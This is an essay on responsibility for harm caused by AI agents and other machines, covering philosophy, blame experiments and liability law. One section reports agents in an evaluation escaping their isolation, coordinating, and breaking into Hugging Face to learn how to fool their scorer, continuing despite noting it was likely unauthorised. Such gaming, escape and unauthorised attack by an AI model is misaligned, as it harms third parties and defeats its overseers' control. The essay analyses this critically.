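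How much the reason adds is debatable. Jane's pain is also a reason for the robot to help, and if she really wants to be left alone, Charlie's goodwill is a poor justification for ignoring that wish. Ho also says the argument doesn't apply to robots that are persons. The difference therefore depends on what these robots lack, and a robot that could take part in human relationships might have the same reasons as Charlie.

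Ho uses T. M. Scanlon's account of blame to argue similarly that robots are less suitable than people to blame human beings. The owner of the bookkeeping firm may feel ashamed if a colleague tells him he should have kept backups, but he may take the same remark from the agent as a suggestion.

The baker loses the same receipts whether a clerk or the agent deletes them. If the clerk deleted them after reading the note, she put her Monday deadline ahead of his livelihood, and he can resent her for that. If the agent is the kind of robot Ho describes, it has no goodwill to withhold from him. He may still have good reason to resent the owner, who let it delete clients' files overnight without asking anyone.

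## Which people answer for harm a machine causes

The baker can reasonably resent the owner of the bookkeeping firm, who let an agent delete clients' files overnight without asking anyone. But suppose the owner had chosen a well-tested agent, told it never to delete the only copy of anything, and checked its work every week. The agent kept adapting to the firm's habits, and after some months it began to treat old receipts as clutter and deleted the baker's between two checks. The baker has lost just as much, but it now seems unfair to blame the owner. Some philosophers expect machines to cause many harms like this, for which someone ought to answer but nobody deserves blame.

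### Machines that learn on the job

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) starts from the idea that people are responsible only for what they can control. A man who buys a candle knows what candles do, so if he burns his house down with one, he is responsible. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because nobody expects a candle to explode. Sometimes neither the user nor the manufacturer is responsible. Matthias imagines a technician on Earth steering a vehicle across Mars in a sandstorm, with radio signals taking 20 minutes to arrive. If the vehicle falls into a hole, nobody is at fault, and society bears the loss.

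Now suppose the vehicle steers itself. It photographs the ground it crosses, records how difficult each stretch was, and avoids ground that looks like the difficult stretches. If it falls into a hole, the technician can say that he gave no command that took it there. The programmer can say that the method was sound, and that the vehicle relied on experience it gathered after landing. The general argument is this:

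1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it, which requires being able to predict its behaviour.
2. Some machines change the rules they act on while they work, in response to surroundings that their makers can't foresee.
3. So nobody can predict or control everything these machines do.
4. So for some of the harm they cause, it would be unjust to hold any person responsible.

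Matthias thinks we can't avoid the problem by giving up such machines, because simpler ones can't do the same work. A person can't always supervise them either. For example, the system that runs 16 lifts in a 90-floor tower decides too quickly for anyone to check. It also has to keep experimenting as the traffic changes, so errors are part of how it learns. If it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour and he misses an important meeting, the manufacturer may be able to prove that waiting times will fall in the long run, but nobody could have predicted that particular wait.

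Someone may still be responsible for the harm. In another of Matthias's examples, a robot dog learns that galloping saves its battery, runs into a small child and injures him. The makers might never have thought of galloping, but anyone could predict that a robot free to change how it moves might one day hit a child, and the makers could have limited its speed. Matthias concedes in a footnote that the lift's manufacturer might be responsible for selling it without proper warnings, but treats this as a separate point. It seems to be the main point, because people do control whether they release a machine.

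Most of today's language-model agents don't change their internal settings while in use, so they don't fit the second premise exactly. They can still be unpredictable, since nobody can work out from a model's settings everything it will do in a new situation.

### Looking for someone to try

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applies a similar argument to war. Suppose an autonomous weapon kills soldiers who have surrendered. If a person had done this, we would try him for a war crime. Sparrow looks for someone to hold responsible and rules out each candidate:

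1. War is just only if there is someone we can fairly hold responsible for wrongful killings in it.
2. The programmers aren't responsible, because they can't fully predict or control a weapon that chooses its own targets.
3. The commander isn't responsible, because the orders don't fully determine what the weapon does.
4. The weapon isn't responsible, because it can't suffer and so nobody can punish it.
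5. There are no other candidates, so it is wrong to fight with such weapons.

Even if the weapon isn't to blame, the premise about the commander is doubtful. Schieman grants that people who let lethal robots loose are, in an obvious sense, responsible for what the robots do. Johannes Himmelreich went further in "Responsibility for Killer Robots" (2019), arguing that commanders have control over whether their weapons cause wrongful harm. A commander who sends a weapon into a crowded village may not know whom it will shoot, but he decides whether to put the villagers in danger.

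John Danaher raised a different worry in "Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap" (2016). When an agent harms someone, people usually want to find and punish a culprit. A robot isn't a suitable culprit, and neither is a programmer who couldn't have foreseen what it would do. Danaher called this desire for retribution without anyone who deserves it a retribution gap. Making a company pay doesn't close the gap. De Jong (2019) explains in *The Retribution-Gap and Responsibility-Loci Related to Robots and Automated Technologies* that settling who will pay is easier than settling who deserves the blame.

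Wanting to punish someone doesn't show that anyone deserves it. A woman whose husband dies in a landslide may also be furious and have nobody to blame. But the desire to punish can do damage if it leads people to turn on a blameless engineer or lose faith in the courts, so even someone who thinks people should be less vengeful could see Danaher's gap as a problem.

### Who was in charge

Nyholm replies that these arguments treat machines as if they acted alone. As his example of the randomising equipment showed, unpredictability by itself excuses nobody. To threaten human responsibility, a machine would have to act independently of people, and Nyholm denies that today's cars and military robots do. People start them, supervise them and can stop or update them. He thinks of people and machines as collaborators of unequal rank, and looks for the people in charge. He uses five cases:

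- *The bank robbery.* An adult and a child rob a bank on the adult's initiative. The child holds the gun and does most of the work, while the adult supervises and is ready to give orders. The adult is responsible.
- *The car with a supervising passenger.* A person rides in a self-driving car, watches how it drives, and would take over if necessary. The passenger is responsible.
- *The car with supervising makers.* The makers monitor the car and regularly update it so that it drives as they think it should. They are the main people responsible.
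- *The commanders' robot.* Commanders set a military robot's goals and will stop using it if it doesn't achieve them. The commanders are responsible.
- *The robot with attentive designers.* The designers watch whether the commanders are happy with the robot, and adjust it if not. Here we have to ask whether commanders or designers bear more of the responsibility, but there is no doubt that people bear it.

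Nyholm says there might be a real responsibility gap if a robot appeared on a battlefield from nowhere and joined the fighting. Actual military robots have engineers who built them and officers who sent them.

The bank robbery differs from the other cases because the child does what the adult intended, whereas nobody riding in a car wants it to crash. A closer comparison would be a case where a parent tells a child to rake leaves and the child swings the rake and hits a neighbour. The parent started the raking and was supervising it, but whether we blame her depends on whether she should have seen the danger and stepped in. Being in charge makes someone the right person to question, but it doesn't by itself make that person guilty.

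Nyholm modelled the two car cases on crashes from 2016. After the fatal Tesla crash in May, the company said the customer had been in control. On 14 February, one of Google's test cars had hit a bus in Mountain View, California, damaging the car but injuring nobody. Human drivers had always been blamed for earlier collisions, but this time Google admitted, "We clearly bear some responsibility". It promised to make its cars better at predicting what buses and other large vehicles will do.

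For cases like these, Nyholm proposes a set of questions, which lead to different people in the two crashes.

| Question | Tesla crash | Google crash |
|---|---|---|
| Who was supervising and controlling the car? | The man riding in it, according to Tesla | Google's staff |
| Who could start it, take over or stop it? | The man riding in it | Google's staff |
| Whose preferences about driving style did it follow? | Mostly Tesla's | Google's |
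| Who was better placed to watch how it drove? | The man on that road, Tesla across all its cars | Google's staff |
| Who understood, at least in outline, how it worked? | Tesla's engineers, and the man to some extent | Google's engineers |

Nyholm adds that we should consider who owns the car and what role each person has. Google built the test car and its own people were using it, so all the considerations point to Google. In the Tesla case, some point to Tesla and others to its customer, but Tesla mentioned only those pointing to the customer in its statement.

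Even those answers may be too demanding of the customer. Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin argued in 2015 that if a car hardly ever needs help, it is unfair to expect its user to pay enough attention to prevent the rare crash. Because all users impose the same risk on others and only luck determines whose car hits someone, they proposed that users share the responsibility through a tax or compulsory insurance. This would compensate victims, but Nyholm points out that it might not satisfy people who want to see someone punished.

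### Partners or tools

Köhler (2020), in *Instrumental Robots*, accepts Nyholm's verdicts about the cars but denies that people collaborate with them. On Bratman's account, two friends walking together differ from two strangers who happen to walk side by side because the friends share an intention. Each friend intends that they walk together, partly because the other intends it too, and intends to do so in a way that fits the other's plans, and both know all this. A passenger and a car don't need to share such an intention, since the car can aim to reach an address while the passenger aims to use the car to get home.

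Köhler thinks we use these machines as instruments, as the police use dogs. A dog's trainer has to prepare it properly for the job, make sure its handler can control it, and warn the handler about the risks. The handler has to keep it away from bystanders and not use it where the danger is too great. If the dog bites an innocent person because the trainer or handler ignored these rules, whoever ignored them is responsible. Köhler argues that similar but stricter rules apply to the designers and users of machines, because they have more control over a machine than anyone has over a dog.

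This also gives Köhler an answer to Matthias about unpredictability. If nobody can predict whether an armed robot will attack the right people, it is reckless to send it into battle. If a machine is reliable but its makers can't rule out every mistake, responsibility depends on how large the risk was, how bad the harm could be, and whether everyone took proper care. If the risk was small and everyone took care, the harm was an accident. Nobody is responsible for it, and nobody ought to be, so there is no responsibility gap.

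Nyholm could drop the talk of collaboration and lose little, since we would ask the same questions about control of a dangerous tool. But Köhler's account handles the child with the rake better, because under it we ask whether the parent took enough care. It also clarifies Köhler's dispute with Matthias. Both accept that some losses are nobody's fault, as when the technician's vehicle fell into the hole on Mars. They disagree about whether harm from a learning machine can be an exception, where someone should answer for it even though everyone was careful.

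On Köhler's view, the careful bookkeeping firm had an accident. The baker may feel that this leaves something out, because the agent, unlike a burst pipe, picked out his receipts and decided to delete them. He has a point if the agent's decision was a wrong that deserves blame, but if the agent was only an instrument, his loss is more like water damage than he thinks.

### People who aren't on the same team

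Responsibility is harder to assign when several people use one machine for different purposes. Nyholm describes a car taking its owner to buy groceries while the company that made it monitors and updates it. The owner sets the destination, and the company determines how the car gets there. De Jong asks whom we should blame if the car crashes halfway. The owner and the company each have a relationship with the car, but they have no shared project and may have different interests. The answer to each of Nyholm's questions could also be a different person, if one can stop the car, another can update it and a third is best placed to watch it. We would still have to work out how to divide responsibility among them.

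We could decide in advance that one party, such as the manufacturer, is always in command. Danaher objected that this may blame people more harshly than they deserve, may discourage companies from building useful machines, and is hard to apply to a loose network of companies with no clear hierarchy. We could instead give everyone involved a small share of blame, but de Jong doubts that the shares would add up to the right amount. *Responsibility Gaps*, a philosophical article, describes such a shortfall as "a deficit" between the responsibility that theories let us assign and the responsibility we feel someone should bear.

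Blame doesn't have to add up in this way. If two people are fully to blame for a fire, the involvement of a third doesn't reduce their guilt. De Jong's worry has more force when there is no serious wrongdoer. Suppose ten people in four companies each make a slip that would normally be harmless, and together the slips kill a pedestrian. None of the ten seems to deserve blame in proportion to a death.

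However, this can also happen with a bridge or a hospital. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the more complex a system of people and technology is, the harder it is to say who is responsible when it fails. De Jong accepts that companies all over the world already make the parts of ordinary cars. Automated cars may make these cases more common by adding more software from more suppliers. But the problem comes from the number of people involved, so it would remain even if the cars were perfectly predictable.

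### Answering without being at fault

Not everyone agrees that a gap would matter. Peter Königs argued in "Artificial Intelligence and Responsibility Gaps: What Is the Problem?" (2022) that those who worry about gaps need to say more clearly when they occur and why they are bad. If self-driving cars killed far fewer people than human drivers do, many of us would accept that nobody was to blame for some of the remaining deaths. The threat of having to pay may keep companies careful even if they can't be blamed. Danaher himself later argued that some gaps could be welcome, because leaving certain tragic choices to machines would spare people the burden of making them.

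Other philosophers think that focusing on blame makes the gap look bigger than it is. Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2021) divide Matthias's problem into at least four. Only one is about who is culpable, and the others are about who can explain the harm to those it affects, who can explain it to the public, and who should work to prevent it. Tigard argues in "There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap" (2021) that our ways of holding one another responsible are varied and flexible enough to cope with new machines.

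In "Can We Bridge AI's Responsibility Gap at Will?" (2022), Maximilian Kiener suggested that people could fill a responsibility gap by choosing to. He argued that, just as a patient can make an operation permissible by consenting to it, someone can make herself answerable for harm a machine causes by declaring, before or after the harm, that she will answer for it. She then owes the victims an explanation. Volvo, Google and Mercedes did something similar when, as de Jong reports, they announced that they would accept full responsibility for collisions their autonomous cars cause.

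Kiener rejected an earlier proposal that military commanders should accept blame and punishment in advance for whatever their weapons do. This seems right, because volunteering for blame doesn't make anyone deserve it. A mother who offers to go to prison for her son's burglary doesn't become guilty of it, though she can promise to apologise to the victims and repay them. But if nobody volunteers to answer for a machine, Kiener's first proposal leaves the gap open.

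Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility* (2024), argues that often nobody needs to volunteer to answer for harm. On this view, a person is answerable for harm if she caused it and had a duty to guard against it, even if she did everything right. Kiener uses Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. It would be callous of him to say that it was bad luck and drive on. He owes the parents an account of what happened, even if it is only that he did his best and is terribly sorry. When software drives the lorry, engineers, testers, safety officials, interface designers and users may all owe the parents an account. Kiener concludes that responsibility is abundant, and that the practical difficulty is dealing with so much of it.

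Shoemaker would disagree about the driver, because he thinks people are answerable only for what reflects their judgement. It is also debatable whether a tester who missed nothing caused the crash at all. But the lorry driver example is convincing, and it suggests that the careful bookkeeper's client, the baker, can expect the owner to explain what went wrong, even though he can't fairly resent him.

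### The agents that broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could attack software. The test, called ExploitGym, asks agents to break into a program and retrieve a hidden piece of data as proof. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work alone found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They took over some of its servers and obtained private data. OpenAI learned of this about a week later.

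OpenAI's staff chose the tasks, and the test was designed to encourage the models to try advanced attacks. When OpenAI disclosed its role, it said it had also switched off safeguards that normally stop models from doing this, to measure the most they could do. But OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that no human directed the agents to attack another company.

The agents arrived at that goal themselves. The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and METR explains that some tasks were impossible. Many agents looked for a way to cheat and quickly found out how to produce the right answers. They then worried that the automated scorer would check how they had got the answers. METR found that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it. They also set goals for one another, and one agent handed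 out hundreds of assignments. The effort was pointless because OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check how answers were obtained.

OpenAI had trained the models that made these choices, and it found that its training had sometimes rewarded them for tampering with their surroundings. In Nyholm's car example, the owner sets the end and the manufacturer determines the means. OpenAI was in both positions, since it set the tasks and had shaped how the agents would carry them out.

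It also had several chances to stop the agents:

- In late May, an internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet when they weren't allowed to.
- On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to agents moving through OpenAI's network. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), on-call staff decided that the evaluation didn't need to stop.
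- On July 5, after the agents' activity had crashed a shared service, the security team opened an investigation. It fixed the weaknesses it knew about, and the tests resumed. The leaders of this response did not know how significant the agents' messages were.
- On July 19, another alert led OpenAI to start shutting down the test runs. By then the attack on Hugging Face was over.

Nobody could have followed the agents in detail. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and METR's investigators had to use other AI agents to help read the records. Matthias was therefore right that people can't always supervise a machine closely. But staff didn't need to read every message to see that agents were getting out of their enclosure, and they could have ended the test without understanding why the agents were doing so.

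OpenAI can be responsible for the attack on Hugging Face even if nobody there foresaw that particular target. A handler who finds his attack dog outside its pen in May and again in June can't claim in July that he had no idea it might bite someone. OpenAI had seen its agents escape, and it was testing their ability to break into computer systems. It also knew that models under test sometimes cheat. In the weeks after the attack, The Decoder reported that METR had documented dozens of similar incidents across the major AI companies. Some companies disclosed their own incidents only after the attack, so those can't count as warnings, but OpenAI had its own observations from May.

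OpenAI had a good reason to switch off the safeguards, since a test with them on would show less of what the models could do. Running without them was defensible while the agents stayed isolated, but became much harder to justify once staff had seen the isolation fail. SAN's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* quotes a critic, Hutchins, who called the company "completely reckless". OpenAI says that, with hindsight, some of the early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Hindsight does make warnings look clearer than they were, but other people in the company knew about the sighting in May, although the on-call staff in June may not have.

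Nyholm concedes that there may be real gaps in responsibility when people lose control of advanced robots and can no longer stop or update them. OpenAI lost track of its agents for days and was not usefully supervising them during that time, but it had started the runs and could have ended them. The July attack therefore looks more like ordinary negligence. A man who falls asleep at the wheel also loses control of his car, and we blame him for driving when he knew he was tired. A better example of a gap would be agents that copied themselves onto computers elsewhere and kept going even though their makers had taken every reasonable precaution.

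It is harder to say who was negligent. The team that saw the first signs in May, the staff who let the test continue in June and the leaders of the July investigation each knew part of what was happening, and each may have a partial excuse. This resembles de Jong's problem, except that all these people worked for one company. Its managers could have made sure that warnings passed between teams and that someone had the job of stopping the test. That they didn't is a reason to blame them, or the company as a whole, more than whoever was on call on June 27.

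Blaming the people involved for negligence leaves no further blame to assign, unless the agents themselves are blameworthy. Negligence may seem too mild a charge, because we would call it a deliberate attack if 700 human contractors had broken into Hugging Face. But The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* quotes Hugging Face's chief executive, who believes that OpenAI had no malicious intent. The people involved therefore deserve less blame than human attackers would, and Danaher could see a retribution gap in the difference. But when a careless zookeeper lets out a tiger and it kills a visitor, we blame him for carelessness and don't feel that a murder has gone unpunished. Unlike a tiger, some of the agents wrote that the attack was probably unauthorised and carried on anyway, which might make them blameworthy.

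Regardless of its legal liability for the attack, OpenAI is answerable in Kiener's sense, because it caused harm that it had a duty to guard against. It has partly answered for that harm by publishing a long report and letting outside investigators read the agents' reasoning. But Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out that OpenAI hasn't published the exact instructions it gave the agents. Hugging Face could reasonably ask for them, since they would show how clearly OpenAI had told the agents to leave other companies alone.

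## How people blame humans and machines

The baker will blame somebody even though philosophers may never agree on whether the bookkeeping agent can deserve blame. Psychologists study reactions like his by giving people short stories about a harmful act and changing who commits it. If one group reads about a clerk and another about a machine, and the stories are otherwise the same, a difference in blame should come from how people think about clerks and machines.

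### The repairman and the robot

In one such story, a train in a coal mine has lost its brakes and is about to kill the four miners on board. Someone could switch it to a side track, where it would kill one man. Bertram Malle and colleagues (2015) ran two online experiments with a total of 316 people. Some read that a repairman was at the switch, and others read that a repair robot was. Scheutz and Malle explain that the story puts norms in conflict to show where people expect different things of humans and robots.

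Participants more strongly expected the robot than the repairman to sacrifice the one man, and they blamed the robot more for leaving the train on course. Perhaps they thought a machine should simply save the most lives, but forgave a man who couldn't bring himself to kill.

A later study, *AI in the Sky*, only partly agrees. In its scenario, a human drone pilot or one of two artificial agents must decide whether to launch a missile. More than 80% of participants said that the agent should launch it, whether it was a human or a machine, but their patterns of blame for the two still differed. The paper's explanation is that people see a pilot as part of a social structure that can justify his decision, for example because his commanders approved the strike. They see a machine this way less readily. If this is right, people can blame humans and machines differently without having any view about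 machine minds.

### Two drivers and one crash

In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) studied crashes in which, unlike at the mine, somebody had made a mistake. In their stories, a car with two drivers kills a pedestrian. One driver steers and the other watches, ready to take over. Sometimes a person steers and a machine watches, and sometimes the machine steers and the person watches, as with Tesla's Autopilot.

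When only one driver made a mistake, participants in the first two experiments blamed that driver about 60 points more than the other on a 100-point scale. It made little difference whether the driver at fault was a human or a machine. When both made mistakes, participants blamed the human about 17 points more than the machine. A machine that did both the steering and the watching got a rating of 68, compared with 57 for a machine that steered the same way while a human watched.

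The size of this effect is uncertain. In the fourth experiment, 375 people read about a crash in a realistic newspaper article, and the human got 11 points more blame than the machine. The fifth repeated this with 2,000 people representative of the US population, and the difference was only 2.6 points. Awad and colleagues worried that juries would go too easy on carmakers when both drivers had erred. Such a small difference is a weak basis for that worry, though most of the demographic groups they examined did lean towards blaming the human more.

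### Punishment that nobody expects to work

When people say they blame a car, they may not mean it morally. We can blame a forest fire for driving people from their homes without wanting to punish it. Lima, Cha and colleagues therefore asked about punishment directly in *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* (2021). They had 3,315 US residents each read about harm done in medicine or war by an AI program, a robot or a human.

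On a scale from 0 to 3, participants rated how much punishment the machines deserved at 1.42 on average, compared with 2.41 for the humans. Yet they rated the machines' awareness of what they had done at only 0.54. They also doubted that punishing a machine would deter it or satisfy the desire for retribution, and they opposed letting machines own anything, though a machine would need property to pay a fine. A smaller, representative sample of 244 people gave similar answers. Danaher predicted such a retribution gap, but many of these participants seemed to recognize themselves that the punishment would serve no purpose.

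Participants might have thought of punishing machines as reprogramming them, since on average they agreed that machines could learn from their wrongs. But those who agreed most strongly didn't want more punishment than the others. Participants also disagreed more than the averages show, since a significant number wanted no punishment for machines at all.

Lima and colleagues also varied how they described the machine. Some participants read that a human supervised it, and others that it was "completely autonomous". When the machine was described as autonomous, participants assigned slightly more blame and punishment to it, less to its supervisor, and more to the manufacturer and the other parties connected with it. Companies may therefore not escape blame by calling their products autonomous.

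### An AI agent that robs banks

Research on current AI agents is newer. For *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) ran five online studies in Britain and the United States about an AI that hacks into bank accounts. Participants rated each party's blame separately from 0 to 100, so they could blame one party more without blaming another less.

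When the user ordered the AI to hack the accounts, participants gave the user a blame rating of 87 and the AI 47. When the user only asked it to make money and the AI chose hacking as the means, the user got 50 and the AI 74. In a third version, the AI also chose the goal, because it had worked out that money would increase its influence. The ratings were almost the same as in the second version, at 49 for the user and 73 for the AI, so having its own motive, even a sinister one, did not increase the blame the AI received.

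The user's blame fell from 87 to 50 partly because asking for money is less wrong than ordering a theft, and not only because the AI was described as more independent. To compare humans and machines more fairly, Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles, so that an AI gave the instructions and a human carried them out.

| What the agent did | Blame when a human did it | Blame when an AI did it |
|---|---|---|
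| Ordered the other to hack bank accounts | 87 | 57 |
| Hacked the accounts on the other's orders | 87 | 47 |
| Only asked the other to make money | 50 | 26 |
| Chose to hack the accounts when asked to make money | 94 | 74 |

Participants gave the human at least 20 points more for the same conduct in every case. This agrees with the crash experiments, but not with all the research in between. Carro and Lagnado cite studies of automated vehicles from 2021 and 2025 in which people blamed the human less than the system. They attribute their own result to people seeing an AI as less autonomous than a person. A person ordered to rob a bank can refuse, and participants may have doubted that an AI could.

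Two further changes to the story show how much a description can affect blame. One split the AI into a language model that planned the theft and a tool that carried it out. The user's blame fell from 50 to 28, although the user still only asked for money. The other added a developer who had skipped the security tests. The user's ratings fell again, even though in this version the user had also left the AI unsupervised. The AI's ratings stayed about the same. Mentioning more culprits therefore reduced the user's blame, and it made little difference whether they were companies or pieces of software.

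### The nearest human

The people in these stories chose to use the AI, but many people work with automated systems that somebody else chose, and they may be blamed when those systems fail. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, uses the term "moral crumple zone" for someone who takes this blame despite having little control over the system. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, but a moral crumple zone protects the technology.

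One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, so the autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots to fly the plane. One of them pulled the nose up until the plane stalled, and they never recovered. News reports concentrated on the pilots' failure to understand what was happening. But Airbus already knew that the sensors could ice up, and had begun to replace them. The two control sticks were not linked, so neither pilot could feel that the other was pushing the opposite way. When the plane tilted too steeply, the computer treated the readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot began to correct the angle, the warning started again, as if he had made things worse.

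Elish argues that the rules for certifying autopilots helped to put the blame on the pilots. Under those rules, an autopilot works properly if it gives the pilot the specified time to take over. The autopilot on Flight 447 had not malfunctioned by that standard, so only the pilots could be said to have failed.

In March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a woman who was pushing her bicycle across a road in Arizona. Video showed the safety driver looking down just before the crash, and the local police chief soon said that Uber was probably not at fault. Two months later, federal investigators reported that the software had failed to recognise the woman as a pedestrian. Volvo, which made the car, had fitted an automatic braking system that would probably have stopped the car in time, but Uber's system disabled it while driving.

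Operators don't always take the blame. In the 1980s, a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave several cancer patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. Elish points out that the technicians could not see the fault. The story also reached the public nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced the cause. Operators seem most likely to be blamed when the news breaks quickly and the public can see what they did, but not what the engineers did. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) extends the idea to the Chernobyl disaster and to AI companies that put a "human in the loop" and then disclaim responsibility.

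It is harder to say when someone is a moral crumple zone, because the term implies that she gets more blame than she deserves. Elish doesn't claim that operators are faultless, and a safety driver who looks away from the road may deserve a lot of blame. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) gives a useful test, which is whether people have reason to fear punishment but lack the discretion to decide for themselves. The Uber driver meets this test only partly, since she could have braked.

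Some bank staff fit it better. In *From Tool to Agent* (2026), Lee, Lee and Mutlu interviewed 16 American workers about the AI systems they used. The six in healthcare were doctors, who took advice from software but made the final decisions. The five in finance worked with systems that approved or refused loans, and they had to explain those decisions to customers. Lee and colleagues call this an "accountability-authority asymmetry", because the worker has to account for a decision that the software has the authority to make. Sixteen interviews can't show how common this is. Having to explain a refusal is also different from being to blame for it, though an angry customer may blame the worker anyway.

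Four studies set in a bank suggest that people who work with an AI may even blame themselves. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) had about 1,800 people read about a two-member team that handled loan applications and did something wrong, such as rejecting people unfairly. Nothing in the story showed which member was at fault. On a 100-point scale, participants rated a person who worked with an AI 7 to 14 points more responsible than a person who worked with another human, even when they had to imagine being that person.

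These results are compatible with those of Carro and Lagnado, whose participants blamed the AI more than a user who had only asked it to make money. Carro and Lagnado's story made it clear that the AI had chosen to hack the accounts, whereas people reading the loan story had to guess who had gone wrong. They seem to have guessed that the AI had less freedom to decide. Nyilasy and colleagues found that beliefs about the AI's autonomy helped to explain the effect, while beliefs about whether it had a mind did not. A worker is therefore most likely to become a crumple zone when nobody can tell what the machine did, so she has a strong reason to want good records.

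### When the machine can't take its share

*The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* (2026) warns that if regulations treat AI agents as things that decide or understand, accountability will shift to a subject that doesn't exist, and companies will use the machine to avoid responsibility. The machine would then be the crumple zone, taking the blame instead of the people behind it.

An experiment with mock jurors gives the warning some support. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to divide fault for accidents involving AI. Each participant read two stories, and about 36% assigned some fault to the AI itself in at least one of them. In one story, much like the baker's, an AI deletes a business's data. One juror gave the AI 65% of the fault and wouldn't separately blame the company behind it, which hadn't been directly involved.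 Another gave the AI 35%, but said it could delete files only if the company's settings allowed it to.

The researchers then told everyone that the AI could not bear legal fault, and asked them to divide the fault again among the victim, the user and the company that deployed the AI. Three jurors had started with the same division for a story about a leaked manuscript: 10% to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. They did very different things with the AI's 15%:

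- One gave all of it to the company, which then had 55%.
- One scaled up everybody's share, so that the victim had 12%, the company 47% and the user 41%.
- One gave the victim 25%, the company 30% and the user 45%, so the company ended up with *less* than before.

When jurors who had blamed the AI divided the fault again without it, the victim or the user ended up with a larger share in 73% of cases. In 27%, the increase was more than scaling up the remaining shares would explain. Nguyen and colleagues call this "blame leakage", a term that implies the company should absorb the AI's share, though they don't fully commit to that view. No group divided the fault twice with the AI included both times, so some of the shifts may also be ordinary changes of mind.

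Blaming a machine can leave its victims worse off, but it is less clear that words like "decides" lead people to blame it. Jurors who attributed more planning or feeling to the AI systems they used every day were hardly more likely to blame the AI system in the story. In the experiment by Lima and colleagues, calling a machine autonomous raised the manufacturer's share of the blame. A better test would describe the same deletion to two groups, telling one that the agent "decided to remove" the folder and the other that the program "removed" it, and then compare how much each group blamed the company.

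### From how people blame to who deserves it

Experiments like these can show that a description misleads people. The user who asked an AI to make money did the same thing whether the AI was one system or two, so a difference of more than 20 points in blame means that at least one group judged badly. But we can't tell which group from the ratings without an argument about what the user ought to have foreseen. Similarly, the crash experiments show that people blame a machine less when a human shares the driving, but not whether they blame it too little in that case or too much when it drives alone.

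Some philosophers think this draws too sharp a line between blaming and deserving blame. Those who build on Strawson's work on the reactive attitudes hold that responsibility consists partly in our practices of resenting, excusing and forgiving one another. Shoemaker has compared being blameworthy to being funny. Nothing would be funny if nobody had a sense of humour, and a joke that never amused anyone would hardly be good. If blameworthiness is similar, what people resent partly determines who is blameworthy, and experiments on blame bear more directly on responsibility than they seem to.

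Even so, people's judgments of blame don't show who is responsible if they misunderstand what happened. Many participants in these studies spent a few minutes on an invented story, and Carro and Lagnado paid some of theirs 75 pence. Practices of blame also include ways of correcting mistakes. For example, a woman may stop resenting a man who trod on her hand when she learns that he hadn't seen it. In 1386 a court in Normandy had a sow hanged for killing a child. Someone who thinks that responsibility depends on our practices needn't say that the sow was guilty, because people who understand pigs better no longer blame them in that way.

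The same could happen with machines, or people could go on resenting them. If people who had worked beside AI agents for years, and knew exactly how they were built, still felt wronged when one lied to them, that would be a strong reason, on Shoemaker's view, to think the agent deserved their resentment. Someone who thinks blame requires a mind that can feel would reply that these people were all making the same mistake.

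## How the law assigns responsibility

When a machine causes harm, a judge may have to decide who pays before philosophers agree on whether the machine acted. Courts usually do this by considering only the responsibility of people and companies. In 2022 a Canadian, Jake Moffatt, asked Air Canada's chatbot about discounts for people travelling to a funeral, and it wrongly told him that he could claim one after his trip. When he sought the money, the airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia rejected this and held the airline responsible for the mistake, because the chatbot was part of its website. The airline had to pay him about 800 Canadian dollars.

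A German court took a similar view of Google's AI search summaries in June 2026. Schneier (2026) reports in *AI and Liability* that the court called the summaries "above all an expression of Google's business activities" and did not accept that users could check the facts themselves. Neither ruling depended on whether the software had beliefs or intentions.

### Nine hundred dollars for the wrong vase

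Suppose the owner of the broken vase tells a shopping agent to buy a replacement for no more than $100. The agent pays $900 for a metre-high floor vase, and the shop doesn't accept returns.

She probably has to pay the shop. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency*, a summary of case law that US judges often follow, treats a program as an instrument of the person who uses it. Almost every US state also lets programs make contracts that no human has reviewed. Her best hope is to recover the $900 from the company that sold her the agent, and she might try three main rules.

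Under the law of negligence, she has to show that the company owed her a duty of care, that it was careless, and that its carelessness caused her loss. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand suggested that it is careless to leave out a precaution if:

B < P × L

Here B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the size of the harm. If the agent makes a mistake like this in one purchase out of 10,000, and the average loss is $500, the expected loss is 5 cents per purchase. The company was careless to leave out software that blocks any payment over the user's limit, since it would cost only a fraction of a cent per purchase. Asking her to approve every purchase might take up 20 cents' worth of her time, so the company had good reason not to require it. In this calculation, the agent's decision counts as a risk the company created, whether or not it was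 really a decision.

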